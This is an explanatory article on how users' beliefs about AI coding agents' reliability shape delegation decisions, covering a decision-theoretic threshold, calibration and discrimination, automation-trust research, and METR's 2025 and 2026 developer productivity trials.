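# Perceived and actual reliability of AI agents in decisions to delegate

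## Delegation, reliability and what a misjudgement costs

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, such as editing files or running code. Users decide which tasks to delegate based on how often they believe the agent gets such tasks right, which they may overestimate or underestimate. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered the same problem decades ago with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and computer scientists have since restated much of it in terms of decision theory.

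A programmer receives a report that an online shop charges some customers the wrong shipping fee. She can trace the fault herself, or she can describe it to a coding agent that will search the code, edit the files and run the tests. She delegates if she gives the agent the job and accepts its patch unless a check finds a problem. She could instead ask the agent where the fault might be and then write the fix herself. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call this consultation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, because she gathers suggestions but keeps the decision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work. Somebody therefore has to answer for the outcome.

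A developer needs different things from an agent depending on how she delegates, even when the code is identical. If she reads a patch before accepting it, the patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and she will probably notice if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch unread, the severity of a failure matters most, since nobody will notice a subtle fault until the software breaks in use. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use these two cases to argue that the evidence a developer should demand depends on how she delegates as well as on the agent.

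An agent's actual reliability is the share of tasks of a stated kind that it completes correctly under stated conditions. This share also depends on what counts as correct. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports, counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a stricter standard, the judgement of the software's maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, which came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. At that ratio, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable patches for about 30% of the reports. METR adds that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback, so the lower figure is not an upper limit on what they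 can do.

An average success rate can also hide differences in how agents fail. Suppose two agents each succeed 75% of the time. The first always repairs three kinds of fault and never a fourth, equally common kind. The second fails at random on a quarter of its attempts, whatever the fault. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference in consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate r on each, and averaging (2r − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.25. The paper defines reliability more broadly than a success rate, to include consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, how predictable the failures are and how much harm they do.

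Perceived reliability is the share of such tasks that the programmer believes the agent would complete correctly. It is easy to confuse with whether the agent saves her time or whether she trusts it. An agent can produce a flawless patch and still take up her afternoon if she has to explain the shop's fee rules and read unfamiliar code, and it can save her the afternoon even when its patch is wrong. She may also misjudge the time saved. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

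In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They treated reliance as behaviour that trust guides but does not determine. Operators may trust a machine but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves, and a programmer with a deadline may delegate to an agent she distrusts.

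### When handing the task over pays

Suppose the programmer puts numbers on her choice. A correct fix is worth V. A failure costs L. Instructing the agent and checking its work costs c, and fixing the bug herself is worth u, once she has allowed for her own effort and her own mistakes. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is the better choice when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > u.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > u + c + L. She should therefore delegate when p exceeds the delegation threshold, the success probability above which handing the task over is worth more than doing it oneself:

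p* = (u + c + L) / (V + L).

With V = 100, L = 150, c = 10 and u = 60, the threshold is 220/250, or 0.88. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time falls below it, largely because a failure loses more than a success gains.

Suppose she misjudges the agent. She believes it succeeds with probability 0.92, but the actual probability is 0.75. She expects delegation to bring her 70, so she hands over the bug and gets 27.5 on average, when fixing it herself would have brought her 60. This is overreliance, which means delegating a task when doing it oneself would have been better. Underreliance means doing a task oneself when delegating it would have been better. If she believes the probability is 0.80 and it is actually 0.95, she expects only 40 from the agent, so she keeps the bug and earns 60, when delegation would have brought her 77.5 on average.

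A mistaken belief about an agent's reliability changes the decision only if the believed and actual reliability fall on opposite sides of the 0.88 threshold. The size of the error is a poor guide to the loss it causes, as a few more cases with the same payoffs show.

| Believed reliability | Actual reliability | Her choice | Value she gets | Value of the better choice | Cost of the misjudgement |
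|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.75 | delegates | 27.5 | 60 | 32.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | does it herself | 60 | 77.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.89 | 0.87 | delegates | 57.5 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | delegates | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | does it herself | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row she underrates the agent by 45 percentage points and loses nothing. When her belief and the agent's actual reliability fall on opposite sides of the threshold, she loses (V + L) times the distance between the actual reliability and the threshold, however far off her belief is. A survey that found people overrating agents by ten points on average would therefore not show whether anyone had made a worse decision as a result.

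The value u depends on a judgement of the programmer's own reliability. If she fixes bugs of this kind correctly 90% of the time, with effort worth 15, then u is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 − 15 = 60, as before. The threshold can then be written as her own success rate minus the effort she saves divided by V + L, which here is 0.90 − (15 − 10)/250 = 0.88. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule for a person who either accepts a machine's recommendation or solves the problem unaided. In its illustration, the person never errs, but solving takes effort worth half a unit, a correct answer earns one unit and a mistake loses one. The threshold is then 0.75, so in this case even someone who is always right should accept advice that is wrong a fifth of the time.

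The higher the stakes, the less the saving in effort matters. If V and L fall to 40 and 60 and the efforts stay the same, the programmer's threshold drops to 0.85. If the original V and L are instead multiplied by ten, it rises to 0.898. At stakes that high, she should delegate only if the agent is about as likely to be right as she is.

She can misjudge that comparison even if she judges the agent correctly. If she takes her own success rate to be 0.96 when it is 0.90, she will value her own work at 75 and set the threshold at 0.94. She will then delegate none of these bugs to an agent that she correctly rates at 0.92, although delegating them would bring her 70 apiece instead of 60. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, based their account of reliance on this comparison between the perceived reliability of the aid and that of one's own work. They expected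 people to overrate themselves, but they also found that people expected too much of machines. Participants who knew that their aid was imperfect predicted about 14 errors in 200 trials from an automated aid and about 46 from another person.

Checking can move the threshold further than any of this. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality, verifiability and reversibility among the properties of a task that bear on delegation. Criticality raises L, reversibility lowers it, and an easy check lowers c. In the extreme case, the programmer's check reveals every failure in time for her to fix the bug herself. She then loses only c on a failed attempt, so delegating is worthwhile when pV + (1 − p)u − c > u, which simplifies to p > c/(V − u). With c still at 10, the threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.25, so an agent that fails most of the time could be worth trying. If such a thorough check raised c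 to 30, the threshold would be 0.75.

Misjudging an AI's reliability can do harm even when it doesn't move someone across the threshold for delegating, because it also affects how much they check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose both whether to delegate and how much effort to spend checking that the AI's result is correct. The return they expect from checking is proportional to the error rate they perceive. A worker who believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%, expects 30 errors in a hundred instead of 35. She therefore undervalues checking by a seventh and may do too little of it, even if she was right to delegate.

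In the same model, the worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best policy is to delegate either always or never, and a slight change in ability or belief can flip it. In Huang and colleagues' example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a success adds 8 to the worker's payoff while a failure subtracts 6. A worker who cannot spot the AI's errors should delegate once doing the task by hand costs more than 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. A worker who overrates the AI by five percentage points would switch at 0.7. How many workers a small misjudgement affects depends on how many are near the threshold, which has to be measured empirically.

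### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that, instead of a single success rate, the agent has a 90% success rate on one kind of bug and 50% on another. The two kinds are equally common, and the programmer gives the agent a 70% chance of fixing either. Her beliefs are calibrated, meaning that they match observed success rates, because the agent fixes 70% of the bugs overall. But she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the tasks an agent will get right from those it will get wrong.

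How much her inability to tell easy bugs from hard ones hurts her again depends on the threshold. At 0.88, she delegates nothing and earns 60 per bug. If she could tell them apart, she would delegate the easy bugs for 65 each and keep the hard ones for 60, gaining an average of 2.5 per bug. If she were new to the code, working alone would earn her only 10 per bug, and the threshold would fall to 0.68. Her belief of 0.70 would exceed it, so she would delegate everything. She would earn 65 on each easy bug and lose 35 on each hard one, for an average of 15. Because her belief is calibrated, she would expect exactly that average, but it is 22.5 less than the 37.5 she would average by keeping the hard bugs.

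A colleague with the same payoffs believes the agent will fix 70% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones. Both estimates are twenty points too low, but he still delegates the easy bugs, keeps the hard ones and earns the full 37.5. Poor calibration can ruin a decision, as it did for the overconfident programmer, but calibration alone doesn't show how well someone delegates. A person's "trust in AI" is usually summarized as a single number, which can't capture discrimination.

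Rabanser and colleagues measure the calibration and discrimination of the confidence that an agent states in its own work, and their measures can also be applied to a user's beliefs. To measure calibration, they group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence.

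*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether people lose more by relying on AI too much or too little, or by following it on the wrong items. It compares participants in experiments on AI advice with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information but must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did when the AI and the human disagreed. The loss from relying too much or too little is the amount by which this constraint reduces the ideal decision-maker's payoff. Any further loss by the participants is discrimination loss, because they followed the AI equally often but on the wrong items.

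Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, another paper by Bansal, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but correcting that alone would have gained them very little, since nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. The size of the shortfall is somewhat uncertain because the main estimate treats the observed outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen them, which overstates how well the ideal would perform. A coarser estimate led to the same conclusions. The experiment also tested only single answers to test questions. An agent that works through twenty steps may give its user more clues about where it will fail, or it may make those clues harder to find.

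How much an improvement in the agent helps also depends on discrimination. If the newcomer already keeps the hard bugs, raising the agent's success on them from 50% to 60% changes nothing for her, because 60% is still below the 68% threshold for delegating. Bansal and colleagues tried to apply this principle by training classifiers to maximise the human-machine team's payoff instead of accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.69 while the team's realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The principle is sound, but training for it proved hard, and the realised payoff fell on all four real datasets.

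### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

Automation researchers have older terms for these errors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance that leads to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Designers or managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. A firm that required its programmers to route every bug through an agent might be guilty of abuse, whatever the programmers believed.

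Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. To explain such cases Lee and See describe how trust can fail to fit a machine's capabilities, and they use three terms for the fit:

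- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. With poor resolution, a wide range of capability produces only a narrow range of trust.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or to its state at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

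The programmer who believes the agent is 70% reliable at everything has poor resolution, because she holds the same belief for capabilities anywhere from 50% to 90%. Her belief also has low functional specificity, because she judges the agent as a whole rather than its skill at each kind of bug. Temporal specificity would matter if the agent's performance changed with the size of the codebase or after an update. Resolution is close to what the literature on prediction calls discrimination, though Lee and See are concerned with an attitude, and Rabanser and colleagues with a stated probability.

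Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse and misuse as departures from rational choice, in which a person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Whether delegation meets that standard can depend on whose gains and losses are counted. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears three tenths of the worker's effort. Unchecked delegation lowers the success rate by ten points, so the employer loses 2.6 per task and saves at most 1.5 in effort. Yet every worker who cannot spot the AI's errors, and for whom the task requires more than 1.4 in effort, does better by delegating. These workers know the AI's reliability exactly, so if the employer sees them delegate too much, the cause is a conflict of interest that correcting their beliefs would not resolve.

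People can also know which option is better for them and still choose the other. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes three kinds of error. In a recognition error, the operator overlooks that there is a choice. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges what the options are worth, and in an action error, the operator knowingly picks the worse one. Only appraisal errors are misjudgements of reliability. The types were hard to tell apart in experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 briefly shown photographs and then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons on their own answers or on an automated detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. In one of these experiments, nearly a quarter of the participants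 said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others wrote that a reward ought to reflect their own performance, which involves no mistake about the detector.

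## The 2025 trial of experienced developers

METR ran its trial between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. METR wanted to measure AI's effect on work the developers would have done anyway (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

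Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, the researchers randomly assigned the 246 tasks, allowing AI on 136 and forbidding it on 110. It matters that the developers defined the tasks before they knew which ones they could use AI for, because AI can inflate the usual measures of output. A developer using AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into three.

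On the 136 tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. It mainly ran Anthropic's language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When a developer finished a task, another contributor usually reviewed the change. The developer then made any corrections the reviewer requested and reported the hours spent before and after the review.

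### Forecast, belief and measurement

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The table converts all the estimates into minutes for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 |
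| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 46 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less | 48 |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 |

METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect as +2% to +39%, or 61 to 83 minutes for a task that would otherwise take an hour. The developers were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, and weeks of working with the tools had barely changed their estimates.

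The forecasts and the later belief come from different questions. The 24% summarises two forecasts that developers made for each of the 246 tasks, which averaged about 112 minutes for working without AI and 85 for working with it. The 20% comes from one exit survey question, which each developer answered once for all the tasks together. An answer of 2 meant AI had made the work twice as fast, so 20% less time corresponds to an answer of 1.25. The researchers held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. The 20% is an average of 16 developers' recollections, weighted by how many tasks each had completed.

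The measured slowdown comes from the time the developers themselves logged on every task. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, a podcast interview, Becker told McKenzie that the developers had written down their forecasts, their actual times and notes on where AI had helped, and still misjudged the effect. Their error is less surprising given that nobody did the same task twice, so nobody saw how long a task would have taken under the other condition. A typical participant had eight or nine tasks with AI allowed and seven without, ranging from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference would be hard to spot among so few tasks of such varied length.

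The experts overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did, and enjoyment of the tools cannot explain their error. They had read a description of the developers, the projects and the trial's design, and METR offered them up to $50, in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast.

The developers got the effect of AI backwards, but they were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on the others. Doubling every forecast wouldn't change the correlation, so it can be high even if the forecasts are wrong on average. Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, concluded that even experts aren't great at predicting how long their tasks will take, and a correlation of 0.64 does leave about 60% of the variance in times unexplained.

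The developers had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, allowing AI did not slow them down. The smaller the saving they forecast, the greater the slowdown. In the terms used earlier, they had some discrimination but poor calibration, because they ranked the tasks sensibly but misjudged the point at which AI would start to save time. If the pattern is real, a developer who wanted only speed would have done best to use AI only on tasks with a forecast saving of at least a third, and would have gained little even there. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish differences between subsets of tasks.

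### Why permission to use AI cost time

Becker stressed to McKenzie that the condition was "AI allowed", not "AI required". A developer who wants to finish quickly and knows how AI affects her speed should be no slower on average when AI is allowed, because she can decline it whenever it would slow her down. Yet the screen recordings suggest that the developers went without AI on only about 16% of the tasks where they could have used it. Either they misjudged the tools, or they wanted something besides speed, or the experiment had changed how they worked.

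Becker and colleagues think misjudgement is probably part of the explanation. They considered 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown and sorted them using the recordings, surveys, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Verdict | Factors |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the project; large and complex projects; low AI reliability; undocumented knowledge that the AI lacked |
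| Unclear (10) | overuse prompted by the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; order of completion; recruitment bias; trading speed for ease; poor first drafts; unskilled use of the tools; waiting for output; failure to get the best out of the models |
| Unlikely (6) | unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; choice of time measure; choice of statistical model; outdated models |

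The case for over-optimism is mostly an inference from the result. Becker and colleagues support it with the developers' mistaken estimates, 24% and 20%, and the argument that developers who knew better would have stopped using AI. They did not vary what the developers believed. To test the explanation directly, researchers could tell half of a group of developers how much AI had slowed people like them and see whether that half used it less. Over-optimism remains a good explanation of why the developers persisted, but the trial does not show how much of the lost time it caused.

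The trial also produced more direct evidence of the AI's reliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's outputs. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the changes and did the work himself.

At such a success rate, developers can lose time even if each attempt looks worthwhile. Suppose an attempt takes six minutes of prompting, waiting and reviewing, and a usable result saves twelve minutes of writing. At a 44% success rate, an attempt saves 5.3 minutes of writing on average, so the developer loses 0.7 minutes per attempt. If he believed that the AI succeeded 60% of the time, he would expect to save 7.2 minutes of writing and would keep trying. This calculation applies the previous section's rule for a fully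 checked task, using minutes instead of money. The times and the 60% figure are invented, and the researchers didn't ask the developers how many outputs they expected to keep. But the example shows how overestimating an AI's reliability could waste hours even if no faulty patch gets through.

Quentin Anthony, one of the 16, described something similar. In IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, he said that people call language models tools but treat them as a magic bullet, and compared them to "a big dopamine shortcut button that may one-shot your problem". On his account, people keep prompting after they should have stopped because they hope to solve the whole problem in one go. Anthony was explaining other people's behaviour as well as his own, and his remarks aren't evidence of how often it happened.

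To see where the time went, labellers went through 128 screen recordings, which covered 143 hours, or 29% of the developers' total time, and noted what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues then dropped recordings that showed cheating, had long broken stretches or differed from the reported time by more than 20%, which left 74 recordings and 84 hours. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more.

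The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting. For a task that grew from 60 minutes to 71, that is roughly six minutes and three minutes respectively. Neither accounts for the eleven extra minutes, especially since the AI must also have saved some time on writing. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), a commentary informed by correspondence with the researchers, points out that many of the tasks with the largest slowdown are missing from this breakdown because labellers took the shorter recordings first.

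The remaining likely causes concern how well the developers could work without AI. They lost more time on the kinds of tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they needed little documentation, though METR collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks. The AI could help a great deal with unfamiliar work. One developer had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project's history, and thought they would have taken him three more hours without it. Another used Cursor to find a helper function in his own project that he hadn't known existed. But the AI often lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. An agent that would help a newcomer may therefore only get in the way of a maintainer who already knows these things.

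### Could the result be an artefact?

Sixteen people are a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The estimate also depends on how one summarises the data. On average the developers took 34% longer on the tasks with AI allowed, but by bad luck these were also the harder ones: the developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

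log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is random variation. The slowdown is e^β − 1, which comes to 19%.

An analysis in logarithms gives a 19% change the same weight on a short task as on a long one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and found a 24% slowdown in total hours, which is usually the figure a manager would want. An interval that allows for the small sample runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, which just includes no effect.

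Recht objected to the regression model itself, which treats the random variations as independent and the effect of AI as the same for everyone. The developers chose the order of their tasks, so fatigue or practice from one could affect the time for the next. He would have reported only the averages and standard deviations of the two groups. The raw averages differ by 34%, which is more than the headline figure. Becker and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an effect of task order, though no developer described choosing tasks in a way that would produce one. They also calculated confidence intervals that allow for similarities between one developer's tasks. Most were close to the original, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

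The overestimate is better supported than the slowdown. METR (2025) judged the evidence for it stronger and thought it more likely to hold in other settings. Even at the favourable end of Lijo's interval, a task that takes an hour without AI still takes an hour with it, whereas the developers believed it took 48 minutes. Recht thought this design could not give a precise estimate of the speed-up, but the trial still convinced him that people are far too optimistic about AI's effect on productivity.

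An average can hide a lot of variation, however, and a quarter of the developers did not appear to be slower with AI. The trial also can't show how many tasks AI helped with, because each task has only one recorded time, either with AI or without it. Suppose that half of all tasks take one hour and half take two, both with AI and without. The recorded times would look the same whether AI changed nothing or halved the time for every long task and doubled it for every short one. Lijo calculates that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

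Using self-reported times made little difference to the measured slowdown. On tasks with recordings, it was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own figures. Missing reviews also made little difference. About 12% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later corrections. When they assumed an hour for such tasks in one condition and none in the other, the slowdown was still 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

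Critics also suspected that the developers were bad at using the tools. Nearly all of them had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor, and METR's training was part of one 30-minute call. If inexperience were the cause, they should have improved with practice. However, leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks of each developer made no clear difference, and neither did experience within the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. Adding his tasks brings the apparent gain down to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether someone with a year's practice would have done better. An unfamiliar editor seems a less likely explanation, since developers who used similar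 editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI.

Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the experiment encouraged developers to use AI more than they normally would. They knew what METR was studying, and several said that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI. In Newman's breakdown of the 246 tasks, only 70 came from developers who said they used AI as normal, while 119 came from those who said they were experimenting with it and 57 from those who said they used it as much as possible. Developers who used it as normal lost less time, but they were still not faster with AI. Becker and colleagues call the evidence unclear because the differences between the groups are small enough to be noise. This weakens the trial as evidence about delegation, since it may overstate how readily these developers would turn to AI on an ordinary working day. It is less clear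 why experimenting with AI would lead developers to believe that it had saved them time.

Newman also raises the opposite worry, that the developers may have worked unusually hard on the tasks without AI to outperform the AI. That extra effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the gap between the conditions did not shrink over the study.

There is little evidence that the developers took longer because they got more done. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and longer code can do the same job. Developers who said AI had led them to widen their tasks were slowed down less than the others, though one would expect them to be slowed down more if the extra scope explained the extra time.

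Or the developers may have preferred easier work to faster work. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. METR paid by the hour, so working more slowly didn't reduce their pay. The researchers had considered bonuses for finished tasks but feared that people would split up their work or lower their standards to earn more. A preference for ease would make using AI reasonable, just as saved effort lowered the programmer's delegation threshold in the previous section. It could explain why the developers used AI so much. But it can't explain their survey answers, because the survey asked about time, and people who knowingly gave up speed for ease should have reported being slower.

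### Time, correctness and the age of the tools

Becker and colleagues compared the time developers believed they had saved by using AI with the time they actually saved. They did not record how often the AI completed a task correctly or ask the developers to estimate it, so the trial does not directly show whether the developers' perceived reliability matched the actual reliability of Cursor's agent. The acceptance rate is at best a rough substitute, because a developer may reject working code that clashes with the project's style, or accept faulty code and repair it. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the AI-allowed tasks and its chat on 48%, so much of the AI use in the trial was closer to consultation than to delegation.

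The projects' high standards still help in interpreting the times. Lijo argues that minutes saved mean little without a count of the errors that slip through, since anyone can save time by not checking. These developers had their reputations at stake, and all of them said they typically submitted only high-quality changes. Changes made with AI needed an average of 15 minutes of work after review, against 9 for the others, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers saw no obvious difference in quality. Because quality was held roughly constant, an AI's mistakes added to the developer's time. In a workplace with laxer review, the same tools might have looked faster but left mistakes to be fixed later.

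Newer tools have also replaced the ones used in the trial. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up people in this same setting. They had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change for some of these projects without help, but it left out documentation or tests or broke the project's style rules. By February 2026, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, although its follow-up experiment could not reliably measure by how much. The 19% slowdown should not be used to predict how a current agent will affect anyone's work. The developers' mistake about their own speed does not depend on the models' age in the same way, because programmers using newer tools still have no record of how long the task would have taken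 by hand.

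## Whether later reports of large gains can be checked

A developer who says that AI has halved her working time is comparing her past week with an imagined week without AI. The more she relies on an agent, the older her memories of working without one become. Her report is still good evidence of which tasks she gives to AI and whether she would be willing to stop using it, since she knows these things better than anyone. If researchers ask her the same question every year, a change in her answers shows that her impression has changed, but not that it is right.

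No fixed correction would make such reports accurate. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates of the time AI saved them were about 40 percentage points too high. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts these developers with the freelancers in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The freelancers finished a self-contained programming task 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at only about 35%. Subtracting 40 points from that estimate would wrongly suggest that Copilot slowed them down.

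Both errors came to light because some people in each trial worked without AI. As agents improved, fewer developers were willing to do so.

### METR's second experiment

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR again randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

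| Developers | Change in completion time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 (37 to 65) |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 (51 to 65) |

METR reports these results as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time. Some secondary summaries have misread the first figure as an 18% slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, responded to posts that made the opposite mistake of presenting 18% as an established productivity boost. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit of AI had grown.

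The main problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

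Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With an agent, six of them take 110 minutes each and the other four take 30. The agent would cut her total time from 20 hours to 13, a saving of 35%. But she dreads having to do the four by hand, so she submits only the six to the study. The researchers properly randomise which of these she does with AI and find a saving of 8%. Recruiting more developers like her would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

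The bias arises only if developers are right about which tasks AI helps with most. Suppose the agent saves ten minutes on each of ten tasks, but the developer wrongly believes it saves far more on four of them. If she withholds those four, the remaining six still give the correct average saving. How far METR's figures understate the gain therefore depends on how well developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most.

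An outside reanalysis of METR's released data offers a rough test. It found that allowing AI reduced completion time by 6% across all developers. On tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, the reduction was 12%, compared with 5% on other tasks. The forecasts seem to have partly predicted where AI would help, as they had in the first trial.

The test is weak, though. The analyst gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger contrast. A cut-off in absolute time also favours long tasks. A predicted drop from ten hours to nine counts as a large saving, but a predicted drop from 50 minutes to five does not.

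The same analyst then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers gained 25%, the largest estimated gain for any developer in the sample. Under these assumptions, the overall saving was about 20%. The analyst says this is an illustration rather than a correction, because nobody has data on the withheld work. The true saving could be higher if developers withheld many tasks like the one that would take 20 hours by hand.

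Agents also made time harder to log. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for ten. She could record 15 minutes or 55. If the task takes an hour by hand, AI saved her 75% of that time by the first entry and 8% by the second. Some developers also abandoned tasks when METR forbade AI on them, and one finished none of them. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing people and tasks.

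METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit. Its view that AI helped developers more by early 2026 is plausible, but it is based partly on conversations with the participants, so it is not an independent check on what developers say. Their refusals to work without AI are stronger evidence that AI helps, because they gave up paid work. But people may refuse because they find working without AI tedious, and the developers in the first trial mostly kept using a tool that had made them slower.

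### Speed and value

METR also tried asking more careful questions in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast because of AI. On three questions about how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

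When AI changes which tasks people do, their gain in speed can differ from their gain in value. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends a tenth of her week on it and the rest on work that AI doesn't affect, doing the same week's work by hand would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. She can truthfully say that AI makes her 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the website by hand, and it may add little to her research.

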